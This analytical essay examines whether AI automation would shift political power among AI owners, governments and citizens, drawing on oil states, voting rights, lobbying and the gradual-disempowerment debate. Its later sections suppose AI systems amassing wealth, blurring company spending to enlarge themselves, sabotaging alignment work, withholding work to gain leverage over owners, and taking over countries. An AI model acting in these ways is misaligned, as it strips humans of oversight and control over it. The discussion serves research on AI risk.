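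Companies find it difficult to coordinate a refusal when each can profit from another's, as OpenAI did, and an agreement between competitors to refuse might violate competition law. Employees may find coordination easier. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket that Clearinghouse reproduces. If scarce researchers at several companies refused the same kind of work, the government could not solve the problem by switching suppliers. Anthropic's competitors also had reasons to worry about the precedent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association for technology companies, warns that the September ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

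Competition between governments has the opposite effect. The pearl merchants had leverage over Sheikh Mubarak because they could work from Bahrain, and an AI company has more leverage over its government if another country will give it electricity, chips and legal protection.

### How hard it would be to seize AI

A state can take an asset and get almost nothing from it. In 1951 Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, including its wells and the refinery at Abadan. The British staff left, the major oil companies refused to buy or transport the oil, and production fell by more than 90%. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia pumped more to fill the gap. Wells were no easier to occupy in the 1970s, but by then oil-producing states had more engineers of their own and more potential buyers, so their nationalisations mostly succeeded.

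AI companies probably depend on their staff at least as much as oil companies did. A fairly small team can keep an existing model running, so a government could seize a company and provide the same service the next day. But building a better model takes researchers, who can resign, move abroad or hold back effort without anyone being able to prove it. This dependence would matter less if AI systems came to do most AI research, because a government that seized the systems could also use them to build better ones. Automation could therefore weaken owners just as they became the main source of tax revenue.

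A model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training it, are files that anyone with access can copy. A government with a copy could run the model without occupying a building, and the owner would still have the original. The owner can also keep a copy in another country, or sell access to the model without ever handing over the files. A company that sells access can cut off a customer at once, as SpaceX could with Starlink, but it gives up most of that power if it installs the model on the government's computers. An owner who wants leverage should therefore prefer to sell access, and a government that fears refusal should insist on having its own copy.

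Data centres are more like oil fields because they can't move, and they also need large power connections that a government can cut. Seized chips would keep working, but they become outdated in a few years. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the best replacements, and most are made in Taiwan. Most governments that seized a data centre would therefore need other countries' cooperation to keep it competitive. The United States is in a stronger position because it has authority over Nvidia and over the headquarters and senior staff of several leading AI companies. If a company spreads its data centres over five countries, each host government can seize only a part, but the company's home government can still pressure the people who run the whole company.

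Law may protect American owners better than technology does. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he lacked the authority, and he gave them back. But if a president seized an AI model during a crisis, a ruling two months later might be too late to matter. Congress could also grant a president the authority to seize AI. And a government can get much of the benefit of ownership by less drastic means. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with grants it had already promised.

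### Ownership and the strength of the state

Who gains political voice seems to depend on who owns the asset and on how strong the state is, meaning how easily it can collect taxes and take over the asset without the owners' cooperation. Private owners do best when the state is weak enough to need their cooperation but strong enough to be worth bargaining with, as Russia was around 2000. A state that owns an asset but can't control it may depend on the people who guard it. In 2013 Libyan guards seized the state-owned oil ports they were supposed to protect and stopped exports for months, while their leader demanded more autonomy and a larger share of oil revenue for eastern Libya.

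Most leading AI companies are in countries with strong states, which weakens the prediction that owners will gain political voice. But the United States and China differ in how far courts can restrain the government, and that could matter more to an AI owner than how much tax the company pays.

| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| **Private ownership** | Owners, who bargain over taxes and rules, as in Russia around 2000 | Whoever controls the government, as in Russia after 2003; owners keep some influence where courts protect them |
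| **State ownership** | Whoever operates or guards the asset, as in Libya in 2013 | Whoever controls the government, which means the ruling family in Qatar, and may mean voters where elections decide who governs |

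## Whether citizens who already vote would lose their influence

Voters benefit from a strong state only while elections decide who controls it. The predictions that owners will gain and that humans in general will lose both depend on the assumption that people lose their political voice once rulers no longer need them. But people can keep a right after the reason for granting it is gone.

### Granting a right and taking one away

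Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting workers vote costs a country's elite 30 a year in taxes and unwelcome laws but secures willing cooperation worth 50, for a net gain of 20. Automation then cuts the value of that cooperation to 10. An elite deciding for the first time whether to grant the vote would now refuse, but one that has already granted it also has to consider the cost of abolishing it. Abolition would save 30 a year and lose 10, a net gain of 20. If it set off strikes, lawsuits and riots that cost 100, it would take five years to pay for itself, and a government facing an election in two years might well let workers keep the vote.

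Automation also reduces how much anyone would lose by abolishing the vote, because strikes do less damage when machines do the work, and riots are less dangerous when machines police the streets. If that loss fell from 100 to 20, the gains from abolition would cover it in a year. The vote would then be safe only if other obstacles, such as independent courts or officials who refuse illegal orders, were strong enough.

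Elected politicians also need votes, whether or not the voters have jobs, so unemployed citizens can still influence them by withholding their votes. But politicians need votes only because the law requires them, and only as long as they can't get around the law.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on democracy and automation, von Knebel (2026) argues that why democracy arose and why it lasts are separate questions. Von Knebel attributes its rise to growing equality, rulers' need for soldiers and employers' need for educated workers, and its survival more to its advantages over autocracy, such as stronger economies, success in war and better use of information. Automation could weaken both sets of causes. Von Knebel considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the main threats, with automated armies and cheaper repression contributing. As inequality grows, the rich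 have more to lose from redistribution and try harder to block it, which makes inequality worse. The rich also gain less from other people's work as it is automated.

This is a good reason to expect democracies to lose some of their lead over autocracies, but a weaker reason to expect established democracies to collapse, because a political system can survive for a long time without outperforming its rivals. The argument about inequality also relies on Boix's theory that the rich resist democracy because they fear redistribution, which Ansell and Samuels dispute. But the early stages of decline may matter a great deal. Von Knebel cites Boese and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid a complete breakdown. Economic development made the process less likely to start but didn't help countries stop it.

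### Democracies with oil

Oil income offers a partial test because it lets a government operate without much tax money from its people. Haber and Menaldo found no general harm to democracy. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and judged that resource wealth had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them.

Andersen and Ross object that this compares each country only with its own past. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratized much faster. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person. By then governments had taken over most of the profits from oil. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the government share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

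This dispute matters less for people who already vote, because it is mainly about whether autocracies become democratic. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on existing democracies.

One of the clearest tests of the difference is by Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, who used data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. They estimated how a country's resource income, as a share of its economy, affects the odds that it will be a democracy the following year, and let the effect differ between autocracies and democracies. In one of their main models, an increase of ten percentage points in that share changes the logarithm of the odds by:

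**in an autocracy: −5.13 × 0.10 = −0.513**

**in a democracy: (−5.13 + 4.88) × 0.10 = −0.025**

The odds that an autocracy will become a democracy thus fall by about 40%, while the odds that a democracy will remain one fall by 2% or 3%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Wiens and colleagues had expected this, because voters who can already monitor and remove a government can also control how it spends the new money.

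A country's politics can affect how much oil it produces, which makes results of this kind hard to interpret. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) avoided much of this problem by using changes in the world price of each country's main export, which few governments can influence. They also found no effect on democracies, but autocracies whose rulers were only moderately secure became more autocratic after a windfall. For example, after the price of oil had doubled in three years, Kazakhstan's president made it harder to register a political party in 2002, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight.

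Norway, the usual example of a democracy that survived oil, is a poor example of a state that no longer needs its people. It had given men and women the vote by 1913 and discovered its first large oil field in 1969, but Norwegians still do the work and pay high taxes. The government saves most of the oil money in a fund and spends only a small part of it each year. Wiens and colleagues place Norway among countries with fairly low resource dependence, where resource income averaged 3% to 8% of the economy. Every country in their high-dependence group, where resource income averaged at least 25%, was an autocracy.

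Research on resource income shows that democracies can survive a moderate amount of it, but there is almost no evidence about democracies that could fund themselves without taxpayers. Caselli and Tesei's model gives some reason for concern. In it, a government with more resource income has more to lose by leaving office and more money to spend on staying there, through vote buying or repression. Small increases make no difference in a democracy, but beyond some threshold the government stops allowing fair competition. If AI replaced most labour, the change would be far larger than any oil boom a democracy has experienced.

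### Former conscripts and pensioners

Many countries have stopped conscripting soldiers without taking away anyone's vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because the army was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later and left the voting age at 18. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and Parliament lowered the voting age in 1969, when it no longer needed to offer young men anything in return for military service. France and Germany later stopped conscripting soldiers too, and their citizens kept the vote.

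Those governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases test only the link with military service. Young people may also have lost some informal influence over decisions about war. The draft gave millions of American families a personal reason to oppose the Vietnam War, while volunteers fought in Afghanistan for twenty years without protests on a similar scale. But far fewer Americans died in Afghanistan, which could also explain the difference.

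Retired people are a better test because most of them neither work nor fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed diverting part of Social Security, the American state pension, into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither house voted on the plan.

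This is fairly strong evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have advantages that a jobless population might lack. They vote at high rates, and younger people support pensions partly because they expect to draw one. If most adults lived on state payments, they would have more votes than pensioners do, but the money would have to come from a small group of owners who never expected to need such payments.

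### Black voters in the American South

In the American South, Black citizens lost their political voice while the economy still depended on their work. After the Civil War, federal law and the Fifteenth Amendment gave Black men the vote, and federal troops partly protected them when they voted. That protection largely ended in 1877. Violence and fraud then reduced Black voting, and from 1890 southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that didn't mention race but excluded most Black voters. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The rules also kept many poor white people from voting.

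Cotton planters needed Black workers throughout this period but could make it very hard for them to refuse work. States could prosecute a sharecropper who left while in debt to his landlord. Police could arrest people without jobs for vagrancy, and states leased convicts to private employers. Several states taxed or prosecuted recruiters who tried to hire workers away. In the formula R(1 − s), R was large but s was close to 1. For example, if Black labour was worth 100 to the planters and they could obtain 95 of that by coercion, the workers' leverage was only 5.

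Being needed therefore secures political voice only if people can also refuse to cooperate. This qualifies Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the state's reliance on people keeps it aligned with them, because a state can rely on people it coerces. Automation would take less from these coerced workers than the basic argument suggests, since they had little bargaining power to lose. It could still make them worse off, because planters at least needed to keep them alive and working.

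The Fifteenth Amendment stayed in force while southern states kept Black citizens from voting. In 1890 a bill for federal supervision of elections passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, and in 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules because, as written, they applied to everyone. After 1896 the Republican Party could win national elections comfortably without southern votes, so it had less reason to defend Black voters there. A government that wanted to make the vote meaningless after automation could use similar methods without repealing the right to vote.

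Black Southerners regained the vote, through organisation and federal enforcement, just as the need for their farm labour was disappearing. Machines picked about half of the American cotton crop in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and the share of Black adults in Mississippi who could vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years. Mechanisation may have helped, because planters had less reason to keep a cheap workforce under control. But Black Americans had also found other kinds of leverage. Millions had moved to northern cities, where they could vote and national politicians needed their support, and boycotts cost southern businesses money.

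### Whose preferences American policy follows

Citizens might lose influence even if they keep the vote. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average American citizens have little or no independent influence on government policy. If they are right, AI could not reduce most American voters' influence by much.

Their conclusion rests on data Gilens collected about 1,779 policies proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each policy, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Policies with more support were more likely to pass, whichever group he looked at. But the groups mostly wanted the same things, which made it hard to tell whom the government was following. So he looked separately at policies where support in two groups differed by more than ten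 percentage points. On those policies, the government seemed to follow the affluent and almost ignore everyone else.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts. The invented figures below show how this can happen. Support among the rich is always 20 points higher than among the poor in the second column and always 20 points lower in the third.

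| Support among the poor | Passed, where the rich are keener | Passed, where the poor are keener | Passed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 of 100 | No proposals | 30% |
| 50% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30% |
| 70% | No proposals | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Whether the rich or the poor are keener on a proposal, it passes more often when more poor people support it. When the two columns are combined, the pass rate is 30% at every level of support among the poor, so their views appear to make no difference. But the pattern within each column doesn't prove that the poor have influence. In both columns, support among the rich rises with support among the poor, so a government that listened only to the rich could produce the same table.

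Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't settle how influence differs between income groups. But he finds that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business and other interest groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the article with him in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). Gelman doubts that the political conclusion changes much, because Enns also finds that a proposal is more likely to become law when the affluent want it more than others do. Enns replies that officials don't have the information to track such differences, so something else must explain the pattern.

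Other researchers have mostly found a smaller bias than Gilens and Page did. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, finds that policy generally reflects the preferences of the rich more closely, but that the size of the gap depends heavily on the statistical model. The gap is smaller in studies of the United States than in studies of other rich democracies. The review also describes work by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, who found that when the affluent and the middle class disagreed about a policy, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. In Europe, according to *No, capitalist liberal democracies – like the US – are not oligarchies*, Persson and Sundell found that policy matched the preferences of high-income people 57% of the time and those of low-income people 54%.

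Ordinary voters therefore probably have some influence. But none of these studies measures the influence of people as rich as the founders of AI companies. An American family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

Automation could also make the interests of rich and poor diverge. A doctor and a warehouse worker both live mainly on wages, so both have reason to fear mass unemployment. Someone who owns AI companies and someone who lives on state payments might disagree much more often, especially about taxes. Policy may match what average citizens want partly because richer people want the same things. If so, the match would weaken as their interests diverged, even if the government kept listening to the same people.

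### Local permission for data centres

For now, citizens have some control over whether AI companies can build data centres, which need local permission as well as land, water and electricity. In *The AI curse* (August 2026), the legal scholar Stephen Holmes considers that permission one of the last forms of leverage citizens have. He cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their own area, and 48% opposed it strongly. Holmes thinks AI could weaken democracy just by making the powerful less dependent on people, even if people remain useful.

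Local permission gives communities leverage only while companies need it. Holmes lists several ways for a government to override a community, including compulsory purchase of land, a federal law that removes local control over building, and emergency powers over the electricity grid. Each would raise s, because the company could build without local consent. Competition between communities also limits their leverage. If one county refuses, a company can often build in the next, so a refusal seriously hurts the company only when many places refuse or when the site has something rare, such as a large power connection.

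Events in northern Virginia, where Holmes sets his opening example, support his view that citizens still have some influence. Data centres provide more than a third of Loudoun County's local revenue, so fiscal-contract theory would predict that the county defers to their owners. But in March 2025 the county's elected board ended automatic approval for new data centres, so each proposal now needs a public hearing. In neighbouring Prince William County, voters removed the chair of the county board in a 2023 primary after she supported a huge data centre project. The outgoing board approved the project anyway, but in 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county had not given the public proper notice.

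In both counties, residents used votes and legal procedure, which don't depend on anyone needing their labour. Holmes wants citizens to ask for more than a veto, including taxes on the gains from automation and democratic control of AI infrastructure. A community's bargaining position is probably strongest before construction, when the company can still lose the site. After that, the community's leverage depends on its power to tax or regulate a building that can't move.

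### Lobbying and election money

AI owners also try to influence governments directly. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets in the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. AI companies and their leaders were therefore funding opposing campaigns.

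These sums show how much the donors wanted to influence the result, but not whether they succeeded. Donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and money on one side can cancel out money on the other. A company that officials already listened to might not need to spend much. The fate of particular measures is better evidence, although it can't show what would have happened without the lobbying.

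| Measure | Position of AI companies and their allies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| A ten-year federal ban on enforcing many state AI laws | Several large technology companies and investors supported it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |
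| California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Industry groups opposed it, but Anthropic supported it | It became law in 2025, with lighter duties than SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act, Bores's safety bill | Industry groups and Leading the Future opposed it | It became law in 2025, after the governor negotiated weaker terms |

The industry failed to prevent two of the laws and lost overwhelmingly in the Senate, which would be surprising if AI owners already controlled policy. But the rules it faced in both California and New York were weaker than the original sponsors had wanted. Companies may find it easier to change the details of a popular law than to stop it, since few voters follow the details.

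Companies can also gain influence by writing the proposals that legislators consider. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part about state laws.

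Research like Gilens's would probably miss this kind of influence, because it starts with proposals that pollsters have already asked the public about. Very few citizens could get their own draft of a national law to members of Congress, so the bill is evidence of unusual access. But Congress has not passed it, and Anthropic had to promise changes once the public could read it, so it does not yet show that the company can get what it wants.

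## Whether owners would lose control of their AI

People still run AI companies and decide what those companies lobby Congress for. The prediction that owners will gain political voice assumes that this will continue. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would not, and that owners would eventually lose influence along with everyone else. This claim needs separate support, because owners could still give the orders in an economy that no longer needs workers or soldiers.

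Owners might become a shrinking part of a much larger economy, still legally own companies they no longer direct, or lose out to rivals who give their AI more autonomy.

### Landowners and industrialists

When Britain began to industrialise, a small class of landowners held much of its wealth and dominated its Parliament. Over the next century or so, they lost ground as a class to industrialists, even though they had money to invest in the mines, canals and railways that industry needed. Some landowners did well, especially those who owned coalfields or land in growing cities, but the decline of the class has become a warning to people who expect to live off their shares in an AI economy.

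Part of the landowners' trouble was that they didn't own the new forms of wealth. Farms and cotton mills are both capital, but owning a farm didn't give anyone a share in a mill. Buying a little of everything, as index funds do now, would have been hard because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in. Many mill owners started with a small loan and expanded out of their profits, so they didn't need landowners' money.

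Landowners also struggled to charge industrialists what their sites were worth. They knew roughly how much grain a field could produce, so they could set a rent that took most of what a tenant farmer earned beyond what he needed to live on. But they did not know what a factory on the same field could earn, so its owner kept whatever it earned above the rent. Human owners could similarly fail to claim all of the profit from businesses that AI systems run, if they don't understand those businesses well enough.

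Even a small leak would matter if it continued. Suppose humans own everything at first, and in each round of investment a fraction k of what they own passes to AI systems. After n rounds:

**human share = (1 − k)ⁿ**

After 100 rounds, humans own 37% if k is 1% and less than 1% if k is 5%. Fast growth could shorten a round from decades to years.

Humans could still be far richer than they are now. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that aristocrats lost relative power without necessarily becoming worse off. This is a fair point about welfare, but a government that gets 1% of its revenue from humans has little fiscal reason to listen to them, even if they are rich.

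The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that the leak would happen. He argues that owners would not need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI invest for them, much as rich people use fund managers. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do receive wages, competition should push wages down towards the cost of the computers they run on, since anyone can create more AI workers by adding computers. The AI systems would then have almost nothing to save. Governments could heavily tax anything they earned above that.

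A commenter on Davidson's post argued that some AI systems or companies would earn more than their running costs, reinvest the surplus, and gain a lasting advantage from their size. Davidson agreed that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but expected them to come close.

Another objection was that good advice from an AI doesn't help people who can't act on it. Most people in the United States and Canada, for example, had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the same restrictions apply at least as strongly to AI systems, so Davidson thinks they mainly benefit the people who can legally invest early. That would concentrate wealth among some humans rather than transfer it to AI systems.

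Shares also keep their value only if the state is willing to protect them. Kulveit argues in the same discussion that the state would matter more once people live on investments or on taxes from AI. Unlike a worker who loses her savings but can still earn, a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing, so a single confiscation could do much more damage in an economy without wages. But confiscation would move wealth to whoever controls the state, as it did in Russia after 2003. People would still control that wealth unless those running the state had also lost control of their AI.

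### Why wealth might stay where it is

A more basic weakness of the comparison with landowners is that they lost to other humans. An industrialist owned his mill and no landowner owned him, so he kept the profits and could use them to enter politics. If the entrepreneur is instead an AI system that the landowner owns, the new mill's profits go to the landowner.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a similar point in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Today, new fortunes partly replace old ones, because founders and early employees own much of a young company while it grows fastest. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people own and pass on to their heirs.

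They also think full automation would remove a limit on inequality. Today, when rich people accumulate more machines, each machine earns less because there are only so many workers to use them. The workers become more valuable, so wages rise. But if robots can do all the work, including building more robots, extra capital keeps earning and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

Most people own little of that capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42 before redistribution and wealth at 0.75. Public shares are above 0.9, and 42% of Americans own none. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after automation, income inequality might settle at about 0.95. The highest level recorded in any country so far is 0.63. Inequality would keep rising if the richest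 people saved at a higher rate or earned higher returns. They often do earn higher returns, and private companies, which small investors generally can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

This supports the prediction that owners, or at least a few of them, would gain. But the mechanism favours whoever saves most and invests best, and that could equally be an AI system able to keep wealth for itself. Suppose AI systems hold 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows 20% a year, while humans hold 99% and spend some of it, so theirs grows 15%. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 108 years. If they started with nothing and had no way to acquire anything, the same difference in saving would have no effect.

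Much therefore depends on whether AI systems can own property, formally or in practice. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let them, because a person can tell her AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. He takes more seriously the possibility that an AI system running a company might blur the difference between the company's expenses and the AI's own consumption. If it buys more computers, an outsider might be unable to tell whether it is investing for the shareholders or enlarging itself. An income tax would miss this spending if the company deducted it as a cost.

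### Taxes collected in the king's name

Kulveit uses the British tax authority as an example of title without control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a lot of say in what the taxes were and could spend the money. Officials still collect tax in the king's name, but he now has hardly any say in what the taxes are or how the money is spent. Kulveit thinks AI systems could likewise collect income in the name of human owners who have little influence over how it is earned or used.

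Kulveit was answering Davidson's claim that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies are very unlikely to lose their power if AI does what it is told. Kulveit doubts that these people control as much as Davidson assumes, because the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it and keeps the job by doing what it needs. He expects the organisation's AI to serve it in the same way.

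Kulveit concludes that this leaves two possibilities in government. If the AI serves the American state as an institution, officials approve whatever it recommends and have little real power. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson replies by asking why officials wouldn't notice the AI pushing them aside and change its goals. He also asks why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

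Another participant in the discussion objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The American colonies won their independence by war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who refused. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the surrender of others, which is much closer to the older idea of an AI takeover than to a gradual loss of influence.

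The objection is mostly right about how the change began, but less so about how it continued. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, though Parliament never abolished the power to do so. In 1760, without a war, George III gave Parliament the income from the crown's lands in exchange for a fixed annual payment. A formal right can gradually lose its effect once its holder has good reason not to use it.

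In these cases, though, the king's power went to other people. Ministers, members of Parliament and eventually voters took over his decisions. They had leverage over him because they could refuse to pay, lend or fight. Even today, a tax official follows laws that human legislators can change. An AI system that does what it is told has no such leverage over its owner. If it refused to work unless its owner gave up some control, it would no longer be aligned in the ordinary sense. The example of the king's revenue therefore shows that an owner can keep legal title after losing control, but it provides little evidence that humans as a whole can lose control.

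Owners could lose control more easily if their AI followed instructions that nobody could change. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to go into trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and they note that an AI may be easier to bind to a fixed policy than a person is. For example, a founder might leave her fortune to an AI trustee with orders to reinvest nearly all of it for 200 years. Even if the trustee obeyed perfectly, no living person would direct the money after her death. A court or legislature could still break the trust if it had the power to enforce its decision.

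Owners might also keep the power to give orders while AI changes what they want. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it influences its consumers, including very rich ones. He thinks people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts affect what Elon Musk believes, although Musk is more than ten million times as wealthy as they are. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas which make someone less effective tend to reduce that person's influence.

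One commenter compared AI-generated culture to Voltaire, whom French aristocrats read despite his hostility to them because few writers on their own side were as witty. But AI could make good writing so cheap that groups defending human control would need only a small share of total spending to be just as entertaining. This hope is reasonable if people freely choose what to read, but less so if a few companies decide what they see.

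### Shares without votes

Company law already lets companies separate ownership from control. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta but has a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

Someone who buys 1,000 ordinary shares in Meta has a claim on its future profits but no practical way to make it refuse a contract or close a data centre, so she has nothing to bargain with. Zuckerberg could do either, though he owns a fairly small part of the shares, and Anthropic's trustees have power over the board without directly owning any of the company.

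This separates ownership from control without taking control away from humans. If Zuckerberg sold his shares, or new trustees replaced the present ones, control would pass to another person or group.

Voting rules establish who may give orders in a company, but they don't ensure that those people know what is happening inside it. Founders with a majority of the votes still rely on managers for information, and would rely on AI systems if those replaced the managers. Investors tolerate a lot of ignorance today because companies usually pay them anyway, and an honest AI manager might keep them better informed than a human one. The arrangement fails if the AI's reports are misleading, or if they are accurate but the owners would lose too much by acting on them.

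### Two teams in a race

Acting on a report takes time. If AI systems can go through in seconds what a human board would discuss for a week, a company that waits for its board may lose to one that doesn't. One defender of the gradual disempowerment argument illustrated this with a contest between two teams, each made up of humans and AI systems, with humans in charge at the start. After a week, only the more powerful team survives.

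Suppose two teams, A and B, each made up of humans and their AI, are competing. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to remain in charge. That condition leaves B's AI with fewer options, so A should win. The humans in the surviving team would then no longer have power, even though both AIs did exactly what their humans asked.

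A critic of the argument objected to the rule that only one team survives, and to the assumption that keeping humans in charge puts a team at a large disadvantage. B's humans could ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible in the long run. The AI could then use the same tactics as A's AI, make all the day-to-day decisions, and let the humans decide how to use what it gained. Keeping them alive in the meantime would take a tiny fraction of its resources.

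In the critic's revised version, two AI companies compete with no government to interfere. A wants only its own AI systems and their successors to have power, while B wants its humans to end up with as much as possible. B is anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. If AI developers have already solved alignment, B gives up almost nothing by protecting its humans, so it wins about half the time.

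If they have not solved it, B spends an extra month on safety. It now wins the race only if it started more than one month ahead, which covers two months of the six-month range. The extra work has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that B wins and its humans stay in control is:

**2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6**

| | A wins | B wins and its humans keep control | B wins but its humans lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
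| Alignment solved, no delay | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Alignment unsolved, one-month delay | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The critic considered this a serious but limited loss, since B's chance falls to a third of what it was. The loss looks worse for humans in general. A's humans don't try to keep control, so in the second row humans lose control in five cases out of six. If both companies took the extra month, neither would fall behind, and the chance that some humans kept control would rise to one half. On these numbers, most of the danger comes from unsolved alignment and from a competitor that doesn't care about human control, and the need to compete makes both worse.

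### Paying for control once or every year

In the revised model, B loses power to safety only once, whereas the original argument assumes that humans who want to stay in charge fall behind a little more in every round. Suppose B starts with as much power as A. If B loses a third of it at the start and then keeps pace, it stays at two-thirds of A's power. If B loses nothing at the start but falls 3% further behind each year, it eventually has far less than that.

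| After | One loss of a third | A loss of 3% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67 | 97 |
| 10 years | 67 | 74 |
| 50 years | 67 | 22 |
| 100 years | 67 | 5 |

For the first 13 years, the continuing harm is smaller than the one-time harm, so people might dismiss it as minor while there is still time to address it.

Davidson thinks AI is unlikely to remain slightly untrustworthy for the many years that a gradual loss of control would take. Davidson's reason is that companies could assign millions of AI systems, each working more than a hundred times as fast as a human, to making AI more trustworthy. If these systems are reasonably well aligned to begin with, they improve their successors, which then do the same work better. If they are badly aligned, they make little progress or sabotage the work, and the result is a more conventional AI catastrophe.

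Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument expect the payments to continue, partly because an owner has to know that an AI is aligned before she can safely rely on it. Thorough checks may be expensive even when they find nothing wrong, and every new system would need them. A rival who skips the checks saves the money each time and, if his system happens to be safe, suffers no penalty.

An obedient AI might also offer to build its owner a successor that would beat the competition and has a 90% chance of being aligned. Accepting once seems reasonable if the owner expects to be ruined otherwise. But if the same choice returns with each generation of AI, and each failure is permanent, the chance that the owner still has control after seven successors is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, even if no AI deceives anyone. Davidson's feedback would have to raise the 90% towards 100% fairly quickly to prevent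 this loss of control.

Owners' spending is also a continuing cost, because a company that pays dividends grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything. This cost should be small if owners want only a comfortable life, which would take a trivial share of a rapidly growing economy. It becomes large if they want to consume a fixed share of everything.

Keeping control of AI seems likely to go on taking some resources, if only because somebody has to check new systems. How much this matters depends on what happens to the team that falls behind. If it can defend itself and keep its property, it loses relative influence but may still grow richer each year. If the leader can conquer it or buy up everything it needs, even a small annual disadvantage could eventually destroy it.

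### Whether a few powerful people could agree to stop

People who can see a harmful race could agree to end it. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy for those at the top, since only a few states and companies would have to agree. They would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and they would deal with each other repeatedly. Cooperation can last even between rivals in a repeated contest, because each side can hold back as long as the other does and retaliate if the other cheats. Because the danger would develop slowly, Davidson also expects people to understand it much better once it has begun, and to have powerful AI to help them respond.

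He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies would all lose control under these conditions. He suggests that competition might at most force them to wait somewhere safe while their AI systems fight, after which they would take charge of the resources the systems won.

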